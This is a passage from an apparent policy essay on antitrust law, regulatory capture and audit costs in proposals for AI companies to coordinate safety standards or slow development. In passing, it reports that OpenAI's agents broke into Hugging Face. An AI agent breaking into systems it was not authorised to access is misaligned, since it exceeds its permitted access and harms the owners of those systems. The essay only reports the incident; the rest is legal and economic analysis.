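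OpenAI's charter has raised a version of this problem for years. It commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and Felstead thinks the result might count as an agreement to restrict output. The promise is so vague that it may never lead to such an agreement.

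An agreement to slow development together, with no test a company could pass to carry on, is closest to the example of three companies releasing one model a year. Hovenkamp thinks a bare agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to survive in court, though he allows that judges might accept one if the threat were powerful enough. He also objects that companies seeking the highest profit can't be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation, and would almost certainly choose much less. That is a good reason not to let them set the pace. But competition may not set the right pace either, because a company that races ahead suffers only part of the harm if something goes wrong.

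### What Amodei and the companies asked for

The second step of the September plan combined an agreement on common safety standards, which is usually lawful, with an agreement on the pace of development, which probably isn't. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei called some forms of coordination on pacing "legally challenging" and said specifically that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. He was therefore asking for companies to be allowed to slow down together, which is a much larger request than permission to write a common test.

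Parts of the idea had come up earlier in 2026. Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The companies then sought something wider. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Only Congress can change the Sherman Act. Regulators can say that they don't intend to sue over a particular plan, which helps a company but doesn't stop others from suing.

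By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI development. Stan reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

Altman's remark could hurt the companies, because a court might infer an agreement if one chief executive publicly proposes a joint slowdown and another publicly accepts. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2007, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, that plaintiffs must show more than similar behavior by competitors. Anyone suing the AI companies would also have to show that they lost something. That looks difficult in Anthropic's case, since METR found in November that the company had sped up.

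### Ferguson's suspicion and the "moat-digging" charge

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay appeared, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask Washington for a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors, and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and said President Trump would set federal policy on AI.

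Ferguson's point about the combination is sound economics. A cartel that cuts output normally leaves an opening for newcomers. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down on their own, a company outside the agreement could catch up and take their customers. Costly rules that kept such a company out would make the slowdown safer for its members. Whether audits and safety standards cost enough to do this depends on which companies the rules cover.

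His criticism applies less well to companies that ask for only one of the two. A developer could support compulsory audits without seeking permission to coordinate, or seek a short exemption that didn't restrict newcomers.

In October the administration went further and called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a profitable company from competitors. Because Law360 attributes the phrase to the administration as a whole, it carries more weight than Ferguson's personal remarks, but it is not a formal legal ruling on any particular agreement.

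By then Ferguson was also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that later agreed on the auditor deadlines with the companies. He therefore helps oversee the White House accord while heading an agency that could sue the companies if they used their meetings about common standards to form a cartel.

That may reassure the companies while they discuss tests and audits, but it gives them no immunity. Informal encouragement from officials is a weak defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to support petrol prices and gone along with it. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions, saying that even tacit approval by government employees would not have protected them.

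### Whether guidance would be enough

Many antitrust lawyers think the companies can do most safety work without a new law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that frontier companies can do more of this work than the dispute over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. A company describes what it plans to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can give similar advisory opinions. Companies could, for example, submit a draft of a common test and the rules for deciding who passes.

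General guidance would help companies that don't want to seek a letter for every project. The two agencies used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In March 2026, Felstead took this vote as a sign that the FTC might be willing to write new ones. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry on the subject, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI companies. Ferguson could support guidance on safety testing and still be suspicious of a slowdown.

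The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and participants that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Joint safety experiments could probably qualify. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a joint slowdown.

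For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One wrote that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and another thought Congress was unlikely to write a coherent exemption. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names, so these informed opinions do not amount to a survey of the profession.

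These experts may agree with Felstead about what the law says. They write that existing rules are enough to distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, but they may accept that a joint slowdown would count as a cartel. One of them objected even to weighing safety against lost competition, arguing that the engineers' case probably rules this out and that the agencies have no expertise in it. On that view, guidance could reduce the legal risk of a common test but could do little for a slowdown.

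Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it. A letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the four consumers from suing in September, and it would not stop a state attorney general from doing so. This hardly matters for a common test, because the companies would probably win in court. A private lawsuit would be a much greater risk for a company that had agreed to stop selling new models for six months.

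The president has a stronger tool in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Participants who keep to the approved terms have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. But the attorney general must first consult the FTC chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. An administration that calls the companies' request an attempt to keep out competitors seems unlikely to make that finding for an agreement to slow AI development.

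### The charge that the request is a ruse

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. But they also propose a way to structure safety talks between companies until Washington provides what they consider real leadership.

Their charge has some support. Companies can share findings, hire auditors and write tests under existing law, so it is an exaggeration to say that safety work in general needs an exemption. A broad exemption would also protect conduct that has little to do with safety. But calling the request a "ruse" implies that the companies don't need an exemption for what they say they want to do, and they probably do need one for a joint slowdown. Felstead reached that conclusion in June, before Amodei's essay, and he opposes giving AI companies a general exemption. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should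 Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he writes, but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, rejects the idea that AI companies need special treatment. According to Hovenkamp, she holds that existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with any dangerous or defective product AI companies make. Karpf reports that she said the FTC could be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable for harm. If she is right, regulators could make companies more careful without letting them negotiate the terms with one another.

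Hovenkamp replies that such enforcement comes after the harm, and asks why the country has so many standards for buildings, electrical goods and medical devices if lawsuits are enough. His reply is persuasive for the worst risks, because the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against a disaster whose cost would exceed everything the company owns. The threat can make a company more careful about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the company will still exist to pay damages. Khan's approach suits these more common harms better, and it doesn't prevent companies from adopting standards as well.

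### What could go ahead without an exemption

Most of an audit-and-standards scheme could start under existing law. When Anthropic lets METR's staff into its offices, or OpenAI hires an auditor, the company makes an agreement with a supplier rather than a competitor. An evaluator who works at several companies has to be careful, because courts can find a conspiracy between competitors who communicate through an intermediary. METR could safely tell OpenAI about a new kind of test failure it had seen elsewhere, but it shouldn't pass on the date of Anthropic's next release.

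Companies could also violate antitrust law if they jointly set a maximum fee for auditors, because courts treat buyers who fix prices much like sellers who do. Paying for audits through a levy set by Congress would avoid this problem.

The proposed Standards Authority could certify auditors and publish tests without an exemption if its criteria were objective and it applied them evenly. An auditor denied a certificate might sue, especially if the members had agreed to hire only certified auditors. A fair procedure would help the Authority defend itself. A 2004 law already shields standards bodies from triple damages if they notify the government and have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. But it doesn't shield the companies that take part, and a body controlled by three founders might struggle to show that its interests were balanced.

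Government supervision could provide more protection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed stockbrokers to charge fixed commissions, which would normally be price-fixing, because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power to supervise them. A standards body that Congress placed under a federal agency, as Hassabis first suggested, might get similar protection for the rules the agency approved. The version the three companies are planning has no such agency, so it can't count on that protection.

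A mutual promise not to release failing models is less certain to be legal, and the companies would be wise to get a business review letter before making one. They could lower the risk by using a published test that independent evaluators run, holding back only the model that failed, and letting its developer release it as soon as it passes. If Hovenkamp is right about what members of a standards body may agree to, such an arrangement should survive an antitrust challenge.

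An agreement to limit the pace of development probably needs an exemption. Felstead suggests amending the law on joint research so that companies can agree to limit output if they can link the limit to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. This exemption would be much narrower than the one the companies reportedly sought. It would protect them only in the United States, but the slowdown Anthropic described would need companies in several countries, each with its own competition law.

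Congress could instead set the limit itself. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term. If Congress adopted the limits on pace that Amodei proposed in November, companies would hardly need permission to agree on them. The limits would also bind developers that wanted to keep going, while an exemption would only allow willing developers to stop.

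## The objection that safety rules protect the largest companies

Large AI companies could gain from safety rules without any exemption from antitrust law, because no court would treat obeying a law as a conspiracy. If Congress made every developer pay for the same audit, the cost would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue but might ruin a small one. Critics suspect that this advantage is why Anthropic and some of its biggest rivals ask for regulation. The economic theory behind this suspicion is decades old and grew out of cases such as airline regulation, trucking regulation and bans on Sunday alcohol sales.

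### The economics behind the objection

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, contrary to the common assumption that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. An industry could ask the government for money, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who then claim a share, so a rule that keeps newcomers out is worth more to the existing companies. When Stigler wrote, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new major airline since 1938.

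Companies can also use regulation against substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of freight if they served two or more railway stations and so competed with the trains. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds.

Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. For example, American drug makers must prove that a new drug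 is safe and effective, and an established company can bear that expense far better than a small one.

Salop and Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a large firm can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a new product standard adds $5 to the cost of each item that small competitors make, but only 50 cents to the large firm's cost. The small firms cut production, and the price rises by $2. The large firm now earns $1.50 more on every item. In general, the large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does, which is most likely when customers keep buying because they have no good alternative. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard could exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

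Unlike the $5 standard, an annual audit costs the same however much a company sells. A small rival that can afford the audit has no reason to charge more for each sale, so the audit weakens competition mainly by driving rivals out or discouraging them from starting. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. Its results may not apply to audits.

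In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) explained how such rules win political support. Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the bars competed with them. Regulators also liked these laws because they were simple to enforce.

The argument can apply to AI even if everyone involved is honest. The public is afraid of AI, perhaps for good reasons. A leading developer shares the fear and proposes compulsory audits, which it can easily afford and may already be commissioning. Legislators agree because voters want action and the developer says the rules are workable. Some smaller developers then give up, others never start, and customers pay more for a narrower choice of models. The leading developer would profit from this whether or not it intended to.

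### Who makes the charge against AI companies

David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI "czar", has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. He has also attacked the idea of an industry standards body. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his warning that voluntary standards and tests would become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage. He may well be right that voluntary standards will become law, but supporters are open about this. The White House accord, which Sacks welcomed a month later, mentions the possibility.

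Chamath Palihapitiya, another investor, responded to Amodei's September essay within hours. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026), he read it as an argument for ending open-source AI and handing "enormous technological and economic power" to Anthropic. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology adviser, uses a hypothetical analogy in which brand-name drug companies design an approval process so expensive that nobody can bring a cheap generic drug to market.

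Other conservative commentators have made similar arguments. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. Carney, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), prefers the term "regulatory robbery" because, in his view, big business created the rules and doesn't need to capture them. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission shares the suspicion, and the administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging".

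Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, is a more surprising critic because he has invested in Anthropic. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports his warning that the regulation Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly, a market that a few companies dominate. He would presumably profit from such an oligopoly, so self-interest is a poor explanation for his warning. Many other critics, such as the technology investors Sacks and Palihapitiya, have something to gain from lighter rules.

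Critics on the left use the capture argument to ask for a different kind of regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulated but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and that outside monitoring needs the backing of serious government penalties. Like Sacks, Karpf can cite Stigler, but he concludes that the companies, rather than the government, should keep out.

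Disagreement over the charge also crosses party lines. Dean Ball, who worked briefly in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, wrote a joint article in The New York Times supporting compulsory audits by independent expert bodies under government supervision. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* quotes their proposal and calls it "the whole game", meaning that it would give Anthropic the protection it wants. But whether the proposal would protect any company depends on which developers need an audit and how much it costs them.

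Several of Anthropic's rivals have endorsed its ideas or similar ones. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, as Karpf noted at the time. In July, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had praised Hassabis's proposal for a standards body, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). This counts against the idea that the rules would favour Anthropic alone, but it doesn't answer the wider objection. All of these companies are large enough to pay for audits, and Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will agree on rules that keep others out. Support from a developer that could only just afford the audits would be much better evidence against that objection.

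### What a fixed cost does to companies of different sizes

Suppose complying with a federal AI law costs every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its securities filing, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The table compares Anthropic with two smaller companies under three versions of the law.

| Yearly revenue | Every developer pays $20 million | Only developers above $500 million in revenue pay | All three share the $60 million total in proportion to revenue |
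| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $68 billion | 0.03% of revenue | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| $500 million | 4% | Nothing at exactly $500 million; 4% just above it | 0.09% |
| $100 million | 20% | Nothing | 0.09% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company pays a fifth of its revenue, a share almost 700 times as large as Anthropic's. Few businesses could lose that much and carry on as before. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws removes this cost completely for the smallest company.

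The threshold also creates a problem for companies just below it. A developer whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would take in $2 million more and owe $20 million. If it kept 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it would need another $100 million of revenue to cover the cost. Some companies might prefer to stay small or sell themselves to a larger one. Legislators could avoid this by phasing in the duties, or by paying for audits through a levy on revenue. Under the levy in the last column, Anthropic would pay about $59 million and the smallest company less than $90,000.

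The $20 million figure is deliberately high. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most thorough audits would cost only several million dollars a year. To reach $20 million, a developer would also have to spend heavily on security, testing staff and legal advice. A basic audit at $500,000, which is within their estimated range, would cost the company with $100 million in revenue 0.5 percent of that revenue.

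Defenders of the rules also point out that training a frontier model is far more expensive than auditing one. The American laws apply to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so reaching that threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $140 million. A $500,000 audit would add less than half a percent to that, and a developer also has to pay for failed runs, data and researchers.

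This is a strong reply for now, but it could weaken as computing gets cheaper. If the same training run cost $35 million in a few years, the assumed $20 million of compliance costs would add more than half to that cost. A fixed compute threshold therefore gradually covers companies with less money, unless lawmakers raise it or combine it with a revenue test. But a higher threshold could exempt dangerous models that are cheap to train.

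### Sacks's "DMV for AI"

In August 2026 Sacks said that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor-vehicle offices associated with long queues. He predicted that models would have to wait for testing and approval, and that the delays would handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). In Sacks's summary of the dispute, Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks considers it "too powerful to centralize".

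Delay could do more damage to a small company than the audit fee. If approval took three months, Anthropic would go on selling its existing models while it waited. A start-up with no other product would earn nothing, and if it spent $30 million a month on staff and computing, the wait would cost it $90 million. A queue could also favour large companies if they had specialists in preparing applications.

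But this criticism applies only to schemes that require approval before release, and neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act requires it. The criticism fits Anthropic's June framework better, because that framework makes tests before release compulsory. Even there, a law could limit the delay by setting a deadline for the tests and funding the testers adequately.

Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. He repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he adds that California's AI law has made this less true. Large restaurant chains probably do find the rules easier to follow, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with food safety rules. The public also broadly accepts driving licences and vehicle inspections. On the race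 with China, Kahn points out that some Chinese rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones.

The restaurant example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but not that they will in frontier AI, which has only a handful of companies and where losing one matters far more than losing a restaurant. Vehicle approval is a closer comparison, because carmakers also need a great deal of money before they can sell anything and, as Kahn concedes, their industry is fairly concentrated. He says regulation isn't the main reason for that concentration, and the same is probably true of frontier AI, given what training costs.

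Amodei replies that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer for the current proposals, and anyone can check it against their texts, but a later Congress or regulator could change the thresholds.

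### When large companies write the standards

The largest companies could also shape the content of the rules. For example, a standard might require every developer to keep a security team on duty around the clock. The leading companies already have such teams, so the rule would add nothing to their costs, but a smaller developer might have to hire twenty people. A standard that instead required a developer's servers to withstand a specified attack would let the smaller company find a cheaper way to comply. Engineers at a leading company might choose the staffing rule without any thought of competitors, because it describes what they already do.

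Legislators are vulnerable to regulatory capture because they lack expertise of their own. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites the analyst Adam Thierer's observation that established AI companies often write the rules they live under. Governments may also depend on the companies' products. Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026) presents work by Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon, who argue that control over information and digital infrastructure gives technology companies a new way to shape the law. They also criticise the classic theories of capture, which they say encouraged policies that allowed Big Tech to grow.

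Companies that influence the rules may not ask for strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed seventeen AI policy experts about how industry influence might distort American regulation. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers pay attention to.

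Strict safety rules can favour large AI companies by keeping competitors out, while weak rules favour them by saving them money and trouble. The state laws passed so far look more like weak rules, since they let developers write their own safety frameworks. A small company could comply fairly cheaply, but the public gets less protection than strict rules would give.

Stigler also noticed that politics can favour small firms. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest got 3.8 percent. Small firms have more influence in politics than in a market, partly because there are so many of them. The exemptions in AI laws fit this pattern. But Stigler was describing industries with many firms, and few small companies train frontier models, so they may have less influence once lawmakers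 and regulators turn to the technical details of the rules. That is one reason seats for smaller developers on a standards body matter.

### Rules that open-weight developers can't meet

As an example of companies attacking a substitute, Stigler wrote that butter producers would like to suppress margarine. For a company that sells access to a closed model, the substitute is an open-weight model. Customers who run one themselves pay only for computing, and the developer can't later raise the price.

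Open-weight developers don't control other people's copies of their models, so they couldn't follow a rule that required identity checks or records of use. According to Asianet Newsable, Palihapitiya expects such requirements to help Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because only a few large companies can meet them at scale. All three rent out the computers on which many customers run AI. If the law made the host responsible for monitoring, open-weight models could remain legal, but customers might have to run them on a large company's servers.

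Palihapitiya also warned in August that people would use the trouble with OpenAI's agents as a reason to "shut down open source", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used* (2026). He expected them to argue that if a company can't control a closed model on its own computers, nobody could control open models that anyone can run. This is a reasonable safety concern, and calling it a pretext doesn't answer it.

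The largest companies have not taken a common position against open-weight models. In July the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter also defended distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. Companies with leading closed models have an obvious reason to dislike this practice, and Willison was surprised that the letter defended it.

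The signatories also had their own interests. Nvidia sells chips both to people who run open models and to closed developers, so it gains when there are more of both. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has presented wide access to AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, while OpenAI backs open models and sells closed ones, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes. Still, the letter is hard to reconcile with a joint plan by the industry's largest companies to destroy open models.

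Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign, and its business depends on closed models, so the charge applies more to it. Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban. Fox Business' *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* reports that he agreed with much of the letter and regards open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. But he doubted that powerful open models would help defenders more than attackers, particularly against biological weapons.

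Legislators could protect most open-weight developers by requiring tests of what a model can do before its developer publishes the weights. Evaluators would try to remove the safeguards by retraining the model, since other people will do this after publication. A model that still couldn't give useful help with a biological weapon would pass, perhaps because its developer had left the relevant material out of the training data. An open-weight developer can meet this requirement, unlike a duty to monitor users.

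If a model has a dangerous ability, a strict test would stop its developer from publishing the weights but might allow a rival to sell a closed model with the same ability behind filters. Closed developers would gain however carefully legislators wrote the rule, because only they can keep control of a model after release. The restriction could still be justified if the danger were great enough. American law also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, so closed American developers might face the same foreign competition as before, while American open-weight developers lost business to foreign companies.

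### What happened after Europe's privacy law

There isn't yet a record of how AI audits affect competition, so the best evidence comes from other rules. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and changed how businesses may handle personal data. It covers companies of nearly every size, and two studies found that small suppliers and newcomers did worse afterward.

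Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and audience measurement, before and after the GDPR took effect. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

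Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most closely. The quick recovery suggests that some websites had dropped suppliers out of caution and brought them back once the rules seemed less threatening.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model, they estimated that in the long run GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third compared with a market without it, before counting any gain in privacy. Nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so when fewer are launched, some future successes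 are lost along with the failures.

The figures from the app study are probably a poor guide to how regulation affects frontier developers. One person can write an app in a few weeks, and a modest legal bill may exceed everything the app will ever earn. A company that can spend $140 million on a training run is unlikely to abandon it because of a $500,000 audit. The GDPR also covers very small businesses, while the frontier AI laws apply to a few large ones.

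The website study is more relevant because it shows how customers can increase concentration even when small suppliers could afford to comply. A hospital that isn't sure which AI models satisfy a new standard may choose a famous company to be safe. This could happen even if the law exempts small developers, since a customer may see an exempt developer as one that lacks a certificate. If customers began to demand frontier audits from every AI supplier, the GDPR's effects would become a much better guide to the effects of AI safety rules.

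Banking offers similar but weaker evidence. Conversable Economist cites Peltzman's observation that the costs of the Dodd-Frank reforms, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, led many smaller American banks to close or merge. But the number of banks in the United States had been falling since the 1980s, so the reforms can't account for the whole decline.

### Whether capture explains support for a slowdown

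A company's motive for proposing a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good. In Yandle's story, the bootleggers' profits didn't prove that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, regardless of what Amodei hoped to gain by talking about it. His motives are a reason to check his evidence and read his proposals closely, and the motives of investors who oppose the proposals are a reason to examine their arguments just as closely.

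Capture may also be a poor explanation of what the companies are asking for. The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that it doesn't explain why their leaders support a pause, and Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agrees that the standard model doesn't apply. The airlines in Stigler's example continued to operate while the government kept new ones out, but a pause would hold back the companies with the most advanced models, and smaller developers might use the time to catch up.

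Cowen prefers to explain the executives' behaviour by their rivalry. Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he writes that each of Amodei, Altman and Musk distrusts the others with extremely powerful AI and sincerely thinks the world would be best off if his own company won. Cowen therefore believes them when they say they are worried about safety, but thinks they are even more worried about losing. He would judge any theory by whether it explains why they kept increasing their spending on computing power while they talked about a pause.

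This makes the executives look more sincere, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about the rules they propose. Someone who believes that only his own company is trustworthy can support rules that favour it and still have a clear conscience. In Yandle's terms, he would be both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Karpf similarly notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

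A pause could also be profitable. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, argues that the large AI companies lose more money with each generation of models and that a moratorium could rescue them by eliminating the competition. On this view, a company that must keep spending just to hold its place would benefit if everyone had to stop. Doctorow's account of the companies' finances is much more pessimistic than their own, but his argument about the incentive doesn't depend on all of it, since any company would save money if it could skip a generation of models without losing customers.

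Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on what the law limits. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If the law caps how capable models may become, the second company can catch up while the leader waits at the cap. If it limits how fast every company may improve, the second company stays behind because it can't move faster than the leader. A complete freeze on training would also preserve the gap. Tabarrok's argument is convincing for a cap on capabilities but much less so for a uniform speed limit, which is closer to what Amodei has proposed.

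### Evidence that would strengthen or weaken the objection

The revenue thresholds will provide an early test of this objection. If an established developer asked Congress to extend the full audit requirement to start-ups, or opposed a levy in proportion to revenue, that would support the critics. If new companies kept crossing the threshold, paying for audits and releasing competitive models, the fear of a closed market would look exaggerated. A shortage of new companies wouldn't prove that regulation was responsible, though, because training costs could keep them out even without audit fees.

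Test results could provide better evidence of whether a standard protects the largest companies. If those companies sometimes failed and had to delay profitable products, that would be evidence against the objection. The objection would be much stronger if their models always passed while rivals' models failed for reasons that had little to do with danger. Outsiders could judge this only if the standards body published its criteria and explained each decision. An exemption for models already on the market would also deserve scrutiny, since most of those models would belong to the largest companies.

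The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* recommends independent regulators and public disclosure of their decisions. It also warns that regulators with wide discretion are more open to informal influence than those who apply clear rules. Clear rules work well for parts of the scheme that change slowly, such as who must have an audit and how a company can appeal. Technical tests are harder to fix in advance because a detailed test may be out of date within months. Regulators will need some freedom to revise these tests, and smaller developers should be able to comment on each revision before it takes effect.

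For open-weight models, whether the objection holds depends on why a model fails a safety standard. If evaluators retrain the model and find that it can help a novice make a biological weapon, the ban on publishing it rests on a finding that others can try to reproduce. If it fails only because its developer can't monitor users, and nobody has shown that it can do anything dangerous, the rule protects closed models without making people safer.

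## The objection that scrutiny is a route to stopping AI development

Some critics fear safety tests that no company could pass, because compulsory audits would then work as a ban on building better models. Their fear is easier to understand given that a few members of Congress openly want to stop development. Critics who warn of regulatory capture have a different concern, that only the largest companies could afford to pass the tests.

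### How an audit could become a halt

Requiring approval doesn't by itself stop an industry. American drug makers need approval for every new medicine, and the Food and Drug Administration still approved 50 in 2024. Companies can meet the burden of proof because they and the agency broadly agree that clinical trials count as proof. Audits would stop AI development if developers had to prove their models safe to get approval and nobody accepted any test as proof.

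*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a similar scheme, in which a developer has to make a safety case, an argument that its model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the developer must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. A strict auditor would therefore have to refuse every such model. Even millions of tests without a failure wouldn't settle the matter, because the auditor could still object that real attackers don't behave like the tests.

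Westover expects the opposite in practice. Because the standards would be vague and the pressure to continue strong, he thinks auditors would probably let dangerous models through, and he lists an overlong pause only among the lesser problems. The more likely mistake may depend on who decides. An auditor paid by the company can lose a client by refusing to approve a model. An official who approves a model that then causes a disaster will get far more blame than one who keeps a useful model off the market.

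An auditor who only reports can't directly halt development. In Illinois, a company will be able to release a model whatever the auditor writes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model but would have to justify the order, so a model would normally stay on sale after an inconclusive audit. If a law required the same tests but made the developer prove safety, an inconclusive audit would normally keep the model off the market.

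### Who fears a halt

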